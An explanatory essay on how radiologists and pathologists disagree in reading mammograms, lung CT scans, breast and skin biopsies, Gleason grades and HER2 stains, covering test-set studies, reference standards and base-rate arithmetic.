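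Some of the spread reflects how cautious each radiologist was. B recommended workup for 25 of the 27 women with cancer and 80 of the 123 without, while J recommended it for 20 and about 14. B would have found five more cancers than J, but about 66 more women would have had tests they did not need. Caution does not explain the difference between C and D. Both recommended workup for 26 of the 27 women with cancer, but D also recommended it for about 30 more women without cancer, so C was better at telling the two groups apart on these films.

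With only 27 cancers, one cancer changes a radiologist's sensitivity by almost four points, so the order in the table is partly luck. When the team showed the same 150 films again five months later, A called 20 of the cancers suspicious instead of 23, and D called 23 instead of 20, so they traded places. J came last and recommended workup for the fewest healthy women both times (11%, then 10%), so J's high threshold looks stable. However, for 100 of the films, the team gave the patient's clinical history in only one of the two rounds.

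For the remaining 50 films, the radiologists had only the woman's age at both readings. The weighted agreement between a typical radiologist's two readings of these films was 84%, with a kappa of 0.57, which is only a little better than the agreement between two different radiologists. Memory probably helped slightly, since three of the ten said they had recognised some of the films.

### One woman in four, or three pairs in a hundred

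Elmore and colleagues counted the most serious conflicts, where one radiologist would have sent a woman home until her next routine mammogram and another would have sent her for a biopsy. This happened for 25% of the women but in only 3% of the comparisons between two radiologists. The figures differ because ten readers form 45 pairs for each woman, and a conflict in any one pair puts her in the 25%. The 25% figure would rise with more readers, even if the readers were no worse.

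Howard thought the pairwise figure of 3% was too low, because even when ten readers split five to five, only 25 of the 45 pairs conflict. But 3% is the relevant figure for a woman who asks for a second opinion, because she gets one pair of readings. The figure would be lower in ordinary screening, because this collection was full of difficult films.

Comparing only whether radiologists recommended a biopsy also misses some disagreement. When two or more radiologists recommended a biopsy for the same woman, they disagreed about which breast to biopsy in 9% of cases.

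Howard found no significant correlation between radiologists' accuracy and their years of experience, type of practice or whether they considered themselves experts, but ten readers are too few to rule out such links. UChicago Medicine's *Ability to read mammograms varies widely* reports that in another mammogram test, the generalists' scores correlated only weakly with their own estimates of their skill, and some who rated themselves advanced did worse than self-described novices.

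### A national sample

Elmore's team recruited nine of its ten radiologists through professional contacts, so they may not have been typical. Beam, Layde and Sullivan (*Variability in the interpretation of screening mammograms by US radiologists*, 1996) dealt with this by choosing 50 accredited US mammography centres at random. At these centres, 108 radiologists read the same 79 screening mammograms. A biopsy or two years of follow-up had established each woman's cancer status.

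The radiologists' sensitivities spanned at least 40 percentage points, and the rates at which they recommended biopsy for women without cancer spanned at least 45. Beam and colleagues reported the lower confidence limit of each range, so these are minimum estimates. Each range depends only on the two most extreme of the 108 readers, and most were closer together, but a woman cannot tell whether her film is being read by one of the extreme readers.

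Beam and colleagues also compared the readers using a measure that does not depend on how cautious each reader is. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a reader's sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that the reader finds a random cancer film more suspicious than a random healthy one. This area varied by as much as 11% between readers, far less than sensitivity did.

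Different thresholds probably explain much of the 40-point span, but differences in ability could explain a good part of it too, because a small difference in area can mean a large difference in sensitivity. Under the usual bell-curve model, a reader with an area of 0.80 who keeps false positives to 10% finds 46% of cancers, and a reader with an area of 0.91 finds 73% at the same false-positive rate.

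Accreditation did not address either problem. Beam and colleagues pointed out that it covered equipment and image quality but not the accuracy of the people reading the images.

### Four readers for every lung scan

In a mammogram test, the reader makes a judgement about a woman, whereas on a chest CT scan the reader has to search a stack of cross-sections for nodules, small spots in the lung that may be early cancers. The Lung Image Database Consortium, which the US National Cancer Institute set up, collected such scans for training and testing detection software.

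Four thoracic radiologists, each at a different institution, read every scan in two phases. In the blind phase, each worked alone and marked nodules of 3 mm or more, smaller nodules, and other abnormalities of 3 mm or more. In the open phase, each saw the other three's marks, without names, and could keep, change or delete their own marks or add new ones, but they did not have to agree. The consortium deliberately left "nodule" undefined because it thought the word covers a spectrum of appearances that a verbal definition may not capture.

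Armato, McNitt-Gray and colleagues (2007), in *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)*, compared four radiologists' readings of 30 scans before and after they saw one another's marks. In the blind phase, 71 lesions were marked as nodules of 3 mm or more by at least one radiologist, and 24 of these (34%) by all four. After the open phase, the numbers were 59 and 27 (46%). The total number of these marks changed little, from 164 to 158. The radiologists withdrew or downgraded 21 marks and added 15, and most of these changes brought them closer to agreement.

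Some radiologists changed their readings more than others after seeing their colleagues' work. Counting marks of every kind, radiologist A marked 47% of the lesions in his or her scans when reading blind and 89% in the open phase, after seeing the others' work. Radiologist B went from 32% to 35%. Kappa rose in eight of the ten pairs of radiologists and fell in two, both involving B, probably because B's partners added many marks that B still left out. The result of an open phase therefore depends on how readily each reader defers to colleagues.

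The open phase also makes it possible to distinguish missed nodules from differences in judgement. Each radiologist had to look at every nodule that a colleague had marked, so by the end all four had seen them all. They still disagreed on 32 of the 59 lesions.

The finished collection has 1,018 scans, which twelve radiologists shared between them. Armato, McLennan and colleagues (2011), in *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)*, gave the final counts for nodules of 3 mm or more:

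| Radiologists who marked the lesion as a nodule of 3 mm or more | Lesions |
|---|---|
| At least one | 2,669 |
| Only one | 777 |
| Two or three | 964 |
| All four | 928 |

These counts come after the open phase, so the four opinions are not independent. When a lesion has only one mark, the other three radiologists have usually looked at it and rejected it. The public files contain only the final marks, so readers of the data cannot work out how much the radiologists disagreed before the open phase. The files also do not identify the radiologists consistently from scan to scan, so nobody can use them to measure how consistent any one radiologist was. The counts also depend on the number of radiologists, since a fifth could only raise the 2,669 and lower the 928.

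Some of the apparent disagreement came from clerical errors. The consortium checked the marks for oddities, such as a lesion that three radiologists had marked and the fourth had not marked at all, and sent questions about 449 of the scans back to the radiologists. The radiologist had meant to place the mark in question in only 25 of those scans. Few test-set studies describe such a check, and those that skip it may count clerical errors as disagreement.

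For most of these scans, the radiologists' marks are the only answer available. The consortium obtained diagnoses for 268 scans and recorded them by patient, without matching them to particular nodules. A developer therefore has to choose whether to treat the 928 lesions, the 2,669 or something in between as correct. The choice of reference also affects how accurate radiologists appear to be. Armato, MacMahon and colleagues (2007) reported that individual radiologists' sensitivity ranged from 24.7% to 100% when measured against panels of two radiologists. Researchers still build on the collection, for example in *Quantifying the Resolution Ceiling of Prototype-Based Few-Shot Segmentation on Sub-Centimetre Pulmonary Nodules* (2026).

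### Finding, naming, measuring and recommending

Modern guidelines turn a description of a nodule into a recommendation, so radiologists who describe a nodule the same way should make the same recommendation. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Application of computer-aided detection for NCCN-based follow-up recommendation in subsolid nodules*, tested this with the categories of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres. Two chest radiologists and three radiology residents in Beijing read 60 screening scans with subsolid nodules, which look partly or wholly hazy on CT. Each reader picked the riskiest nodule, classified it as solid, part-solid or nonsolid, measured it, and used the guideline to recommend follow-up immediately or after 3, 6 or 12 months.

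Fleiss's kappa for the recommendation was 0.44. The recommendations differed in 234 of 600 pairwise comparisons between readers (39%), and by six months or more in 165 (27.5%). In 29 comparisons, one reader recommended waiting a year and the other recommended a scan within three months or an immediate investigation. These choices mattered because 29 of the 60 patients had lung cancer. The average reader recommended a one-year wait for about four of the 23 cancers that appeared as part-solid nodules.

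Wu and colleagues traced each of the 234 differences to its source. In 62, the readers chose different nodules. In 83, they chose the same nodule but classified it differently, and in 89 they agreed on the nodule and its type but measured it differently. Kappa for the recommendation was 0.75 on the 17 scans where all five readers chose the same nodule and type, and 0.16 on the 19 scans where they agreed on the nodule but not its type. The subsets contain different mixtures of cases, so the kappas are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large. The guideline worked well when readers gave it the same inputs, but their inputs usually differed.

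Measurement caused disagreement mainly near a cut-off, and the same effect appears in the lung consortium's figures. All four radiologists marked 928 of the 2,669 lesions as nodules of 3 mm or more, but all four marked 1,547 as nodules of some size. Ignoring the 3 mm boundary therefore made the readings unanimous for more than a third of the lesions that had lacked a unanimous mark. Two readers can agree that a lesion is a nodule and still be recorded as disagreeing because their measurements differ by a fraction of a millimetre.

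Software can give readers a common measurement. Two weeks later, Wu's readers repeated the task with a program that listed, classified and measured the nodules, and kappa rose to 0.62. Differences of six months or more fell from 27.5% to 15.8%. Readers who consult the same list tend to agree even if it is wrong, but sensitivity on the part-solid cancers also rose, from 83% to 92%. Practice may explain some of the gain, because every reader used the software in the later round.

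Mammograms have few such cut-offs, and radiologists differ more in what they notice and how they judge it. After Elmore's test, eight of the ten radiologists met to discuss six of the films on which they had differed most. One film was from a woman without cancer. Three of the ten had called it normal, one probably benign, four indeterminate and two suspicious. A radiologist who had called it normal was "fairly shocked" on seeing it again, having missed the asymmetry around the nipple. Another had noticed the asymmetry and read it as malignant, while a third had noticed it but thought that this part of the breast often looks uneven. They also agreed that irregular, branching specks of calcium are suspicious but disagreed about whether some specks were irregular enough to worry about, which a shared vocabulary could not settle.

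### Conditions of the test

The films in a test set are harder to read than those in daily practice. Of Elmore's 123 women without cancer, 70 had a film that the hospital had originally called abnormal. Of all its mammograms that year, the hospital called fewer than one in five abnormal. A radiologist who recommended workup for 40% of the healthy women in the test would not recommend it for that many in a clinic, where most films are unremarkable. Howard expected that an ordinary mixture of films would have raised agreement, but it would also have contained too few cancers to measure sensitivity.

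The radiologists also knew that they were taking a test. Howard pointed out that this could make them report every doubtful shadow for fear of missing a cancer, or take less care because no patient depended on them. When asked whether they had given the films the same consideration as in their own practice, seven said yes, two said they had tried, and one said no. *Community radiologists vary widely in how they interpret the same screening mammograms*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes wide differences among 24 radiologists in everyday practice, so the variation also occurs outside tests.

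Radiologists taking a test also lack help they normally have. Elmore's readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison and could not order another view. The team asked them to avoid "indeterminate" where possible, but one was uncomfortable with this and kept using it often. In a clinic, an extra view would have settled many of these doubts within days. The radiologists recommended workup for 11% to 65% of the healthy women. Most of these women would have had more images, and only some would have gone on to a biopsy.

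The known answers have limits. Five of the 27 cancers were found more than a year after the 1987 mammogram, and the hospital had originally called one of the 27 films normal. Some of these cancers may have been invisible in 1987, in which case no reader could have scored 100%. All 27 diagnoses also depended on a pathologist's reading of a slide, and in at least six of the women the cancer was still confined to the milk ducts, the category next to atypia.

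## Test-set studies of pathologists

Investigators who test pathologists rarely have an independent standard like the biopsy results used in the mammogram tests, because the final diagnosis is normally made from the slide itself. They instead compare pathologists with one another or with a small panel of specialists who studied the same slides.

Much of this work has focused on breast biopsies because of atypical ductal hyperplasia, a narrow category between usual hyperplasia (a harmless overgrowth of duct cells) and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS). Atypical ductal hyperplasia is a form of atypia and raises the risk of later cancer. In one common definition, given in *Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy* (Baker, Hasteh and Blair, 2012), the cells look like those of low-grade DCIS but fill the ducts only partly, occupy fewer than two ducts, or measure less than 2 mm in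 total. A small difference in size around the 2 mm limit can therefore determine whether doctors watch a woman closely or treat her for carcinoma with surgery and radiation.

### Experts with and without shared criteria

In 1991, the pathologist Juan Rosai asked five leading breast pathologists to classify borderline lesions using their usual criteria. Baker and colleagues give the results for the ten ductal lesions. All five experts agreed on none of them, exactly four agreed on two, and exactly three agreed on five. The experts must have split two, two and one across the three categories on the remaining three lesions. So for at least three of the ten lesions, one expert saw harmless hyperplasia and another saw carcinoma in situ.

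Stuart Schnitt and colleagues responded in 1992 with a study in which six experts diagnosed 24 lesions. Before the test, they gave each expert a written summary of the criteria used by David Page, one of the six, and a set of teaching slides. All six agreed on 14 lesions (58%), at least five on 17 (71%), and at least four on 22 (92%). No expert consistently gave more benign or more malignant diagnoses than the others.

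Shared criteria are the obvious explanation for the improvement. *Intraductal Proliferative Lesions of the Breast*, a lecture by Rosai (2015), lists the readers in both studies. Three of the six readers in the second study (Robert Fechner, Richard Kempson and Page) had also taken part in the first, where the group did not agree unanimously on any lesion. Six readers are also less likely to be unanimous than five, which makes the rise from 0% to 58% more impressive.

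But the two groups read different lesions, and nobody measured whether the two collections were equally difficult, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the rules. A better experiment would have had the same readers judge the same lesions before and after the instruction. The comparison does show that experts can agree on most such lesions when they accept one set of rules, though not whether Page's rules put the boundaries in the right places.

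Later results were less encouraging. In a 2011 study by Jain and colleagues, which Baker and colleagues also summarise, nine pathologists read 81 lesions. All nine agreed on 32%, and at least seven agreed on 63%. In 2006, Ghofrani and colleagues sent 230 pathologists a drawing of a partly filled duct beside an unmistakable area of DCIS. Of these pathologists, 56.5% called the duct atypical hyperplasia and 43.5% called it DCIS. They could not have overlooked a cell or misjudged a nucleus in a drawing, so they must have been applying different definitions.

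### The B-Path study

The early studies tested mostly specialists on a small number of lesions. The Breast Pathology study (B-Path) tested the pathologists who diagnose ordinary patients. Elmore, Longton and colleagues reported it in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015). Elmore had also led the 1994 mammogram test.

The team grouped 19,498 cases from New Hampshire and Vermont by original diagnosis and drew 240 biopsies at random from within the groups. They included extra cases of atypia and DCIS, and extra women who were in their forties or had dense breasts. One laboratory cut new slides. Three internationally known breast pathologists then read every case independently and held four full-day meetings to settle their differences. The diagnosis they agreed on became the reference standard. For each case, they picked the slide that best represented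 that diagnosis.

The team invited 691 pathologists in eight states, and 252 agreed to take part. Half were assigned at random to this study, and 115 finished it. Each read 60 of the cases without a time limit, knowing only the woman's age and the type of biopsy. The reading form had 14 diagnostic terms, which the team condensed into four categories. The team didn't define the terms for the pathologists, because it wanted to know how they would diagnose the cases in their own practice.

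The 115 pathologists produced 6,900 readings:

| Panel's diagnosis | Read as benign | Read as atypia | Read as DCIS | Read as invasive cancer | Matched the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 1,803 | 200 | 46 | 21 | 87% |
| Atypia | 719 | 990 | 353 | 8 | 48% |
| DCIS | 133 | 146 | 1,764 | 54 | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 3 | 0 | 23 | 637 | 96% |

Overall, 75.3% of the readings matched the panel's diagnosis. Of the 1,706 that did not, 1,495 were one category away. Serious conflicts were rare, but in 21 readings a pathologist diagnosed invasive cancer where the panel saw a benign condition.

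Agreement was lowest for atypia, where fewer than half of the 2,070 readings matched the panel. Pathologists read these cases as benign (719 times) about twice as often as they read them as DCIS (353 times). The mismatches were spread across many cases and readers, so removing a few poor pathologists or confusing slides would not have solved the problem.

More experienced pathologists agreed with the panel slightly more often. Those who saw fewer than five breast cases a week matched it on 72% of readings, compared with 80% for those who saw 20 or more. Agreement was 81% for pathologists with a primary academic post and 74% for those with no academic affiliation. Pathologists with specialist training in breast pathology, or whose colleagues regarded them as experts, matched the panel on 79% of readings, compared with 74% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.055).

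### The panel's own readings

The three panel members had also disagreed before their meetings. Working independently, all three gave the same diagnosis in 180 of the 240 cases (75%). Their individual diagnoses matched their later consensus in 90.3% of readings overall, but in only 80% of readings of atypia cases (173 of 216).

These percentages overstate the panel members' accuracy relative to that of the 115 participants. Each member helped write the answer key and could argue for their own diagnosis at the meetings, so a member's first reading had a good chance of becoming the consensus. An equally skilled fourth expert who had not attended the meetings would probably have scored lower.

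The participants also seem to have required more abnormality than the panel did before calling a case atypia. In 719 readings they called a case benign that the panel had called atypia, and in only 200 they did the reverse. Among the panel members' own first readings, the corresponding counts were 18 and 15. If a panel with a higher threshold for atypia had set the reference, many of those 719 readings would have counted as correct.

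Elmore and colleagues tested this to a limited extent. They found 17 cases in which the panel members had initially disagreed and the final consensus differed from the participants' most common diagnosis. Using the participants' diagnosis for those 17 cases, or leaving them out, barely changed the results, so the main figures do not depend on a few contested cases. However, the test left the reference for the other 223 cases unchanged. The team conceded that there was no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than the participants' did.

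Pathologists do not reliably agree with themselves about atypia either. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists reread breast biopsies they had diagnosed months earlier. They repeated 92% of their diagnoses of invasive cancer and 84% of DCIS, but only 53% of atypia. A pathologist who repeats about half of their own atypia diagnoses is unlikely to match a panel on much more than half.

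### Objections to the test

B-Path alarmed patients and angered many pathologists. In Halasey's *A highly criticized JAMA study raises public anxiety and professional frustration* (2015), a roundtable, David Dabbs of Magee-Women's Hospital called B-Path a "fabricated study with severe limitations". The other two speakers, Kenneth Bloom and Eric Walk, both medical officers at diagnostics companies, also criticized the study.

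Critics complained that the cases were unusually difficult. Atypia made up 30% of the test set but only 4 to 10% of American breast biopsies. This certainly lowered the overall agreement of 75.3%. It had much less effect on the 48% agreement for atypia, which was calculated only from atypia cases, because the team had drawn cases at random within each original diagnosis. Of the 94 participants who answered a follow-up survey, 74% said they often or always saw cases like these in practice. This is evidence that the individual cases were realistic, but not that the mixture was.

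Other studies confirm that how cases are selected can greatly affect error rates. The evidence review *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label* reports an earlier analysis by Segnan and colleagues of how often pathologists misread benign lesions as DCIS. The rate was 0 to 3.2% in studies with consecutive, random or stratified samples, and up to 34% in studies of cases that doctors had sent for a second opinion. B-Path's rate was 2.2%, within the range for representative samples.

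Dabbs objected most strongly to the use of a single slide per case. In practice, a pathologist can look at several slides, order deeper cuts and apply special stains. More material would have resolved some doubts, so the test probably overstates how often the final diagnoses would have differed. But the panel had looked at the same slides, and had chosen each one because it showed the diagnosis well. So the lack of other slides cannot explain why readers interpreted the same slide differently.

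Dabbs also argued that a pathologist's diagnosis depends on what the hospital will do next. When a small needle sample might show low-grade DCIS, many pathologists write "atypia", because surgeons will then remove the whole area and the pathologist can decide with more tissue. This caution is sensible, but a test would score it as an error. It could account for some of the 146 readings in which participants called DCIS atypia. It does not explain the 719 readings in which they called atypia benign, since a benign result would normally have ended the investigation.

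The participants could not ask a colleague either, although Bloom said that most pathologists would do so for atypia or a first diagnosis of cancer. The B-Path data allow a rough estimate of how much this would help, because participants recorded for each case whether they would have wanted a second opinion. They wanted one for 2,451 readings, and 63% of those matched the panel, compared with 82% of the other 4,449. Pathologists therefore had some idea of when their readings were uncertain. But they did not want a second opinion on about 800 of the 1,706 readings that differed from the panel's, so consultation at their own request would have missed nearly half of the mismatches. Hospitals that require a second reader for every biopsy would have caught more.

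Walk blamed the choice of readers, 95% of whom had no fellowship training in breast pathology. But the study's aim was to measure how practising pathologists diagnose breast biopsies, and most pathologists who do this work are not breast specialists. The specialists on the panel also had trouble with atypia.

### From the test set to the population

Elmore and colleagues responded to the complaint about difficult cases with a second analysis in 2016, which combined the B-Path readings with the mixture of diagnoses found among American women in their fifties. This let them estimate how often a panel would confirm a pathologist's diagnosis, which is what a patient wants to know. The first analysis had measured how often pathologists matched the panel's diagnosis.

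According to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, the panel would confirm an estimated 92.3% of all diagnoses, and would consider 4.6% too severe and 3.2% not severe enough. If these rates held for the roughly 1.6 million breast biopsies done in the United States each year, the panel would change the diagnoses of more than 120,000 women.

| Pathologist's diagnosis | Panel would confirm | Panel would choose something less severe | Panel would choose something more severe |
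|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 97.1% | none possible | 2.9% |
| Atypia | 37.8% | 53.6% | 8.6% |
| DCIS | 69.7% | 18.5% | 11.8% |
| Invasive cancer | 97.7% | 2.3% | none possible |

In the test, pathologists were twice as likely to rate the panel's atypia cases too low as too high, but in the population, most women diagnosed with atypia have a slide that the panel would call benign. Both can be true because the first finding is about cases the panel called atypia, and the second is about cases the pathologists called atypia. The test set had equal numbers of benign and atypia cases, and pathologists called atypia in 200 readings of benign cases and 990 readings of atypia cases. If benign biopsies outnumber atypia by ten to one, the same error rates produce 2,000 false calls of atypia for every 990 that the panel would confirm.

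AHRQ PSNet's *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens* (2015), a government summary of the original study, states that pathologists tended to overdiagnose atypia specimens. This is wrong for the test itself, in which 35% of readings of those specimens were too low and 17% were too high. The statement is close to the later estimate, however, if it is taken to mean that a woman's atypia diagnosis is likely to be too high.

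Reweighting the test's four categories to match a realistic mix of biopsies cannot by itself raise agreement from 75.3% to 92.3%. Most biopsies are benign, and participants matched the panel on only 87% of benign cases, so the result would be below 92%. The second analysis must have used finer categories. The test set was designed to include two benign cases with overgrown tissue for every one without, and pathologists probably find those without it easier. Giving these easier cases their true weight would raise overall agreement.

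The estimate also has limits, according to The ASCO Post. It applies to women in their fifties who had film mammograms, and it still assumes that pathologists see one slide per case and don't consult colleagues. In practice, additional slides and second opinions may make diagnoses more accurate. However, a diagnosis of atypia is less reliable with the realistic mix of cases in the population. It matched the panel's diagnosis 74% of the time in the test (990 of 1,336 readings), but an estimated 38% of the time in the population.

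### Moles and melanomas

Elmore had a personal reason to study skin next. Three independent interpretations of a biopsy of her own skin had ranged from benign to invasive melanoma. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) tested how pathologists classify growths of pigment-producing skin cells, from common moles to melanoma.

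This study also used 240 biopsies, with one slide each, and a panel of three specialists. 187 pathologists from ten states each read 48 cases, producing 8,976 readings. At least eight months later, 118 of them reread the same cases on glass slides, in a new order and without knowing they had seen them before. The study therefore measured how often pathologists disagreed with each other and with their own earlier readings.

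The pathologists used an average of ten different diagnostic terms for each case, and 36 of them together used 18 different terms for one slide. Many of these terms would lead to the same treatment, so the team grouped them into five classes by what a doctor would do next.

| Class and typical diagnosis | Usual treatment | Same pathologist chose this class again | Readings that matched the panel |
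|---|---|---|---|
| I: common mole, mild atypia | None | 77% | 92% |
| II: moderate atypia | Remove a margin under 5 mm | 35% | 25% |
| III: severe atypia, melanoma in situ | Remove a margin of 5 mm to 1 cm | 60% | 40% |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | Remove at least 1 cm | 63% | 43% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | Remove at least 1 cm, possibly test lymph nodes and give drugs | 83% | 72% |

Overall, pathologists gave a case the same class in both rounds 67% of the time. When they called a growth moderately atypical in the first round, they did so again about a third of the time. Two different pathologists agreed with each other less often than one pathologist agreed with their own earlier reading, but agreement varied across the classes in the same way.

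The last two columns measure different things, so class I has a higher figure in one than in the other. The 92% is for cases that the panel put in class I, which were only 25 of the 240 and mostly obviously harmless. The 77% is for cases that the pathologist put in class I the first time, including many that the panel thought more serious.

Elmore and colleagues again converted their results to a realistic mixture, using data from a large health plan in which 83.1% of such biopsies belonged to class I. They estimated that a panel would confirm 82.8% of diagnoses. The arithmetic is simple enough to check by multiplying each class's share of biopsies by its rate of agreement:

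0.831 × 92% + 0.083 × 25% + 0.045 × 40% + 0.022 × 43% + 0.019 × 72% ≈ 83%

Class I alone accounts for more than 76 of those 83 percentage points. On the same assumptions, a pathologist who called every biopsy a harmless mole without looking at it would match the panel 83.1% of the time. The population figure is reassuring for the average patient, who has a mole, but it is almost no guide to how well pathologists recognise melanoma.

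A German study avoided several of the objections to the American tests. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, collected 792 consecutive lesions that dermatologists at eight hospitals suspected were melanoma. Eight experts with a median of 34 years' experience saw the patients' clinical details and independently classified the lesions as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, mole or another diagnosis.

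All eight experts agreed on 424 lesions, or 53.5%. They were unanimous on 64% of the moles and 49% of the invasive melanomas, but on only 10 of the 73 non-invasive melanomas. Fleiss's kappa was 0.74 for moles, 0.73 for invasive melanoma and 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma. Among the invasive melanomas, the experts were unanimous on 74 of the 96 thicker than 1 mm but on only 23 of the 103 thinner ones. Neither an artificial mixture of cases nor a lack of expertise can explain these results.

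The study also shows how one reader can shape a reference standard. At least five of the eight experts agreed on 720 lesions, and the team let the most experienced expert decide the other 72. This pathologist, who diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the others, assigned it to 37 of the 72. Almost a fifth of the invasive melanomas in the published collection (37 of 199) therefore have that label because of a single reader with a low threshold for it. Haggenmüller and colleagues released the collection for research, including AI development.

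### Narrow categories in the middle

Pathologists reading breast and skin biopsies agree well about clearly benign tissue and established cancer, but poorly about everything in between. The same is true of biopsies of the womb lining. *Factors associated with interobserver variation amongst pathologists*, a systematic review, includes a 2014 study in which nine specialists classified these biopsies using four categories. Kappa was 0.67 for normal tissue, 0.52 for cancer, 0.35 for benign overgrowth and 0.27 for the precancerous stage just before cancer.

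Some of this pattern would appear even if readers were equally good at judging every lesion. Suppose that severity is a continuous scale, and that a reader's judgements scatter around a lesion's true position in a bell curve of the same width for every lesion. Let the middle category be two standard deviations wide. The reader will correctly classify a lesion at the centre of that category 68% of the time and one just inside its border 48% of the time. The average for lesions spread evenly through the category is 61%. The reader will correctly classify an obvious cancer two standard deviations beyond the last boundary 98% of the time. The middle category has a lower rate because it has a boundary on each side, so no lesion in it can be more than one standard deviation from the nearest boundary.

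Using fewer categories can raise agreement. The nine womb specialists all agreed on 39% of biopsies with four categories, 58% with three and 69% with two. Kappa rose less, from 0.43 to 0.53 and 0.59, because chance agreement also rises when there are fewer choices. Merging categories does not harm patients if doctors treat the merged groups alike, but otherwise it hides a difference that matters for treatment.

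In an editorial on the second B-Path analysis, quoted in The ASCO Post, Alexander Borowsky and Laura Esserman of the University of California proposed changing both the names of the diagnostic categories and the treatment. They argued that "atypia" triggers surgery in almost every setting, and that the word "carcinoma" pushes women with low-grade DCIS and their doctors towards aggressive treatment. If neighbouring categories led to similar care, disagreement between them would do less harm.

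### Grading prostate cancer

Pathologists also disagree about how aggressive a tumour is, even when they all know it is cancer. For prostate cancer they use the Gleason system, devised in the 1960s. The pathologist grades each of the tumour's two main gland patterns from 1 (nearly normal) to 5 (no recognisable glands) and adds the two grades. The total, from 2 to 10, helps doctors choose between monitoring, surgery and radiation.

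William Allsbrook and colleagues tested the Gleason system in two linked studies in 2001. In one, ten specialists in urological pathology graded 46 needle biopsies. The team sorted the scores into four groups (2 to 4, 5 to 6, 7, and 8 to 10), and at least seven specialists gave scores in the same group for 38 biopsies. The other eight included low-grade tumours and tumours on the border between two patterns.

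The team then compared 41 general pathologists in the state of Georgia with the specialists on the 38 consensus cases. Kappa among the general pathologists was 0.44, even though the team had removed the cases that divided the specialists. When the general pathologists disagreed with the specialists, they usually graded too low. They did so in 47% of readings of tumours scored 5 to 6, 47% of those scored 7, and 25% of those scored 8 to 10.

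The Gleason results match the breast and skin results only at the severe end. The mildest tumours were among the most disputed, probably because the lowest Gleason grades are close to both benign tissue and the next grade. Pathologists have since almost stopped giving scores of 2 to 4 on needle biopsies, which removed one disputed boundary. The consistent undergrading is more hopeful than random scatter would have been, because pathologists can learn to correct a shared bias.

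### HER2 and the moving boundary

HER2 is a protein on the surface of breast cancer cells, and some tumours have far too much of it. Laboratories stain the protein, and a pathologist scores the intensity and extent of the colour as 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+. Patients with a score of 3+ can receive drugs that target HER2, and a score of 2+ leads to a genetic test. For two decades, 0 and 1+ both meant "negative" and led to the same treatment, so it hardly mattered whether pathologists could tell them apart.

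In Halasey's roundtable, Dabbs recalled that American guidelines on HER2 testing were a response to disagreements between local and central laboratories. Bloom said the guidelines required laboratories to validate their tests and prove their competence before reporting results, and Walk said they had greatly reduced concern about the testing. The guidelines addressed the boundary between positive and negative, which decided treatment at the time.

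That boundary moved when trastuzumab deruxtecan, an antibody that carries chemotherapy to cells bearing HER2, was found to help patients whose tumours have only a little of the protein. Doctors now distinguish HER2-low tumours (1+, or 2+ with a negative genetic test), HER2-ultralow tumours (faint staining in at most 10% of the cells) and HER2-zero tumours (no staining). Reading a slide as 0 instead of 1+ may now affect which drugs a patient can have.

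Aileen Fernandez and colleagues at Yale examined this part of the scale in 2022 with 18 pathologists and 170 biopsies. Concordance was 26% in distinguishing scores of 0 from 1+, compared with 58% for 2+ from 3+. The new treatment rules depended on a distinction that the scale's designers had never needed to make reliable.

Breast pathologists at the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) studied the even finer division into low, ultralow and zero in a paper published in *The Breast*. UAB News' *UAB breast pathologists publish on reproducibility of HER2 testing in breast cancer* (2026) describes consistency between pathologists as a major challenge in separating these groups. The line between ultralow and zero is the hardest to draw consistently, because it can depend on whether a pathologist notices faint staining in a handful of cells and believes it is real.

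## Disagreement in routine practice

Pathologists and radiologists in a hospital, unlike those taking a test, see mostly unremarkable cases and can look up earlier scans or ask a colleague. Researchers who study this work cannot choose the cases and seldom know the right answer, so they rely on hospital records, such as those of second opinions and of patients who come back ill.

### Thirty percent and four percent

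Radiologists still quote both error rates from Garland's example, a low one for all films and a high one for abnormal films only. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) gives an average of 3 to 5% for day-to-day work and 30% for retrospective studies of selected cases. If 100 of 1,000 films are abnormal, a reader who misses 30% of the abnormal films and wrongly calls 2% of the normal ones abnormal, as Garland's experienced readers did, makes 48 errors, an overall error rate of 4.8%.

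| | Reader says abnormal | Reader says normal | All films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal films | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Normal films | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| All films | 88 | 912 | 1,000 |

The reader missed 30 of the 100 abnormal films (30%) and made 48 mistakes in 1,000 films (4.8%). A patient who has a report would want to know how often reports with the same result are wrong. Of the 912 people whose films the reader called normal, 30 (3.3%) have an abnormality, and of the 88 whose films the reader called abnormal, 18 (20%) have none.

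The 4.8% error rate also depends on the hospital's mix of patients. The same reader would make 34 mistakes (3.4%) if 50 of the 1,000 films were abnormal, and 104 (10.4%) if 300 were. Two departments can therefore report error rates that differ threefold even if their radiologists are equally good.

Error rates measured in daily work fall in this range. University of Texas researchers who reviewed reports from six community hospitals found a mean error rate of 4.4%, and a review of 6,703 cases read by 26 radiologists found 3.5%. But these rates include only the mistakes that reviewers noticed. A reviewer who also misses 30% of abnormalities, independently of the first reader, would catch only 21 of the 30 misses in the table. Reviewers who can see the original report probably catch even fewer, because the report inclines them to agree with it.

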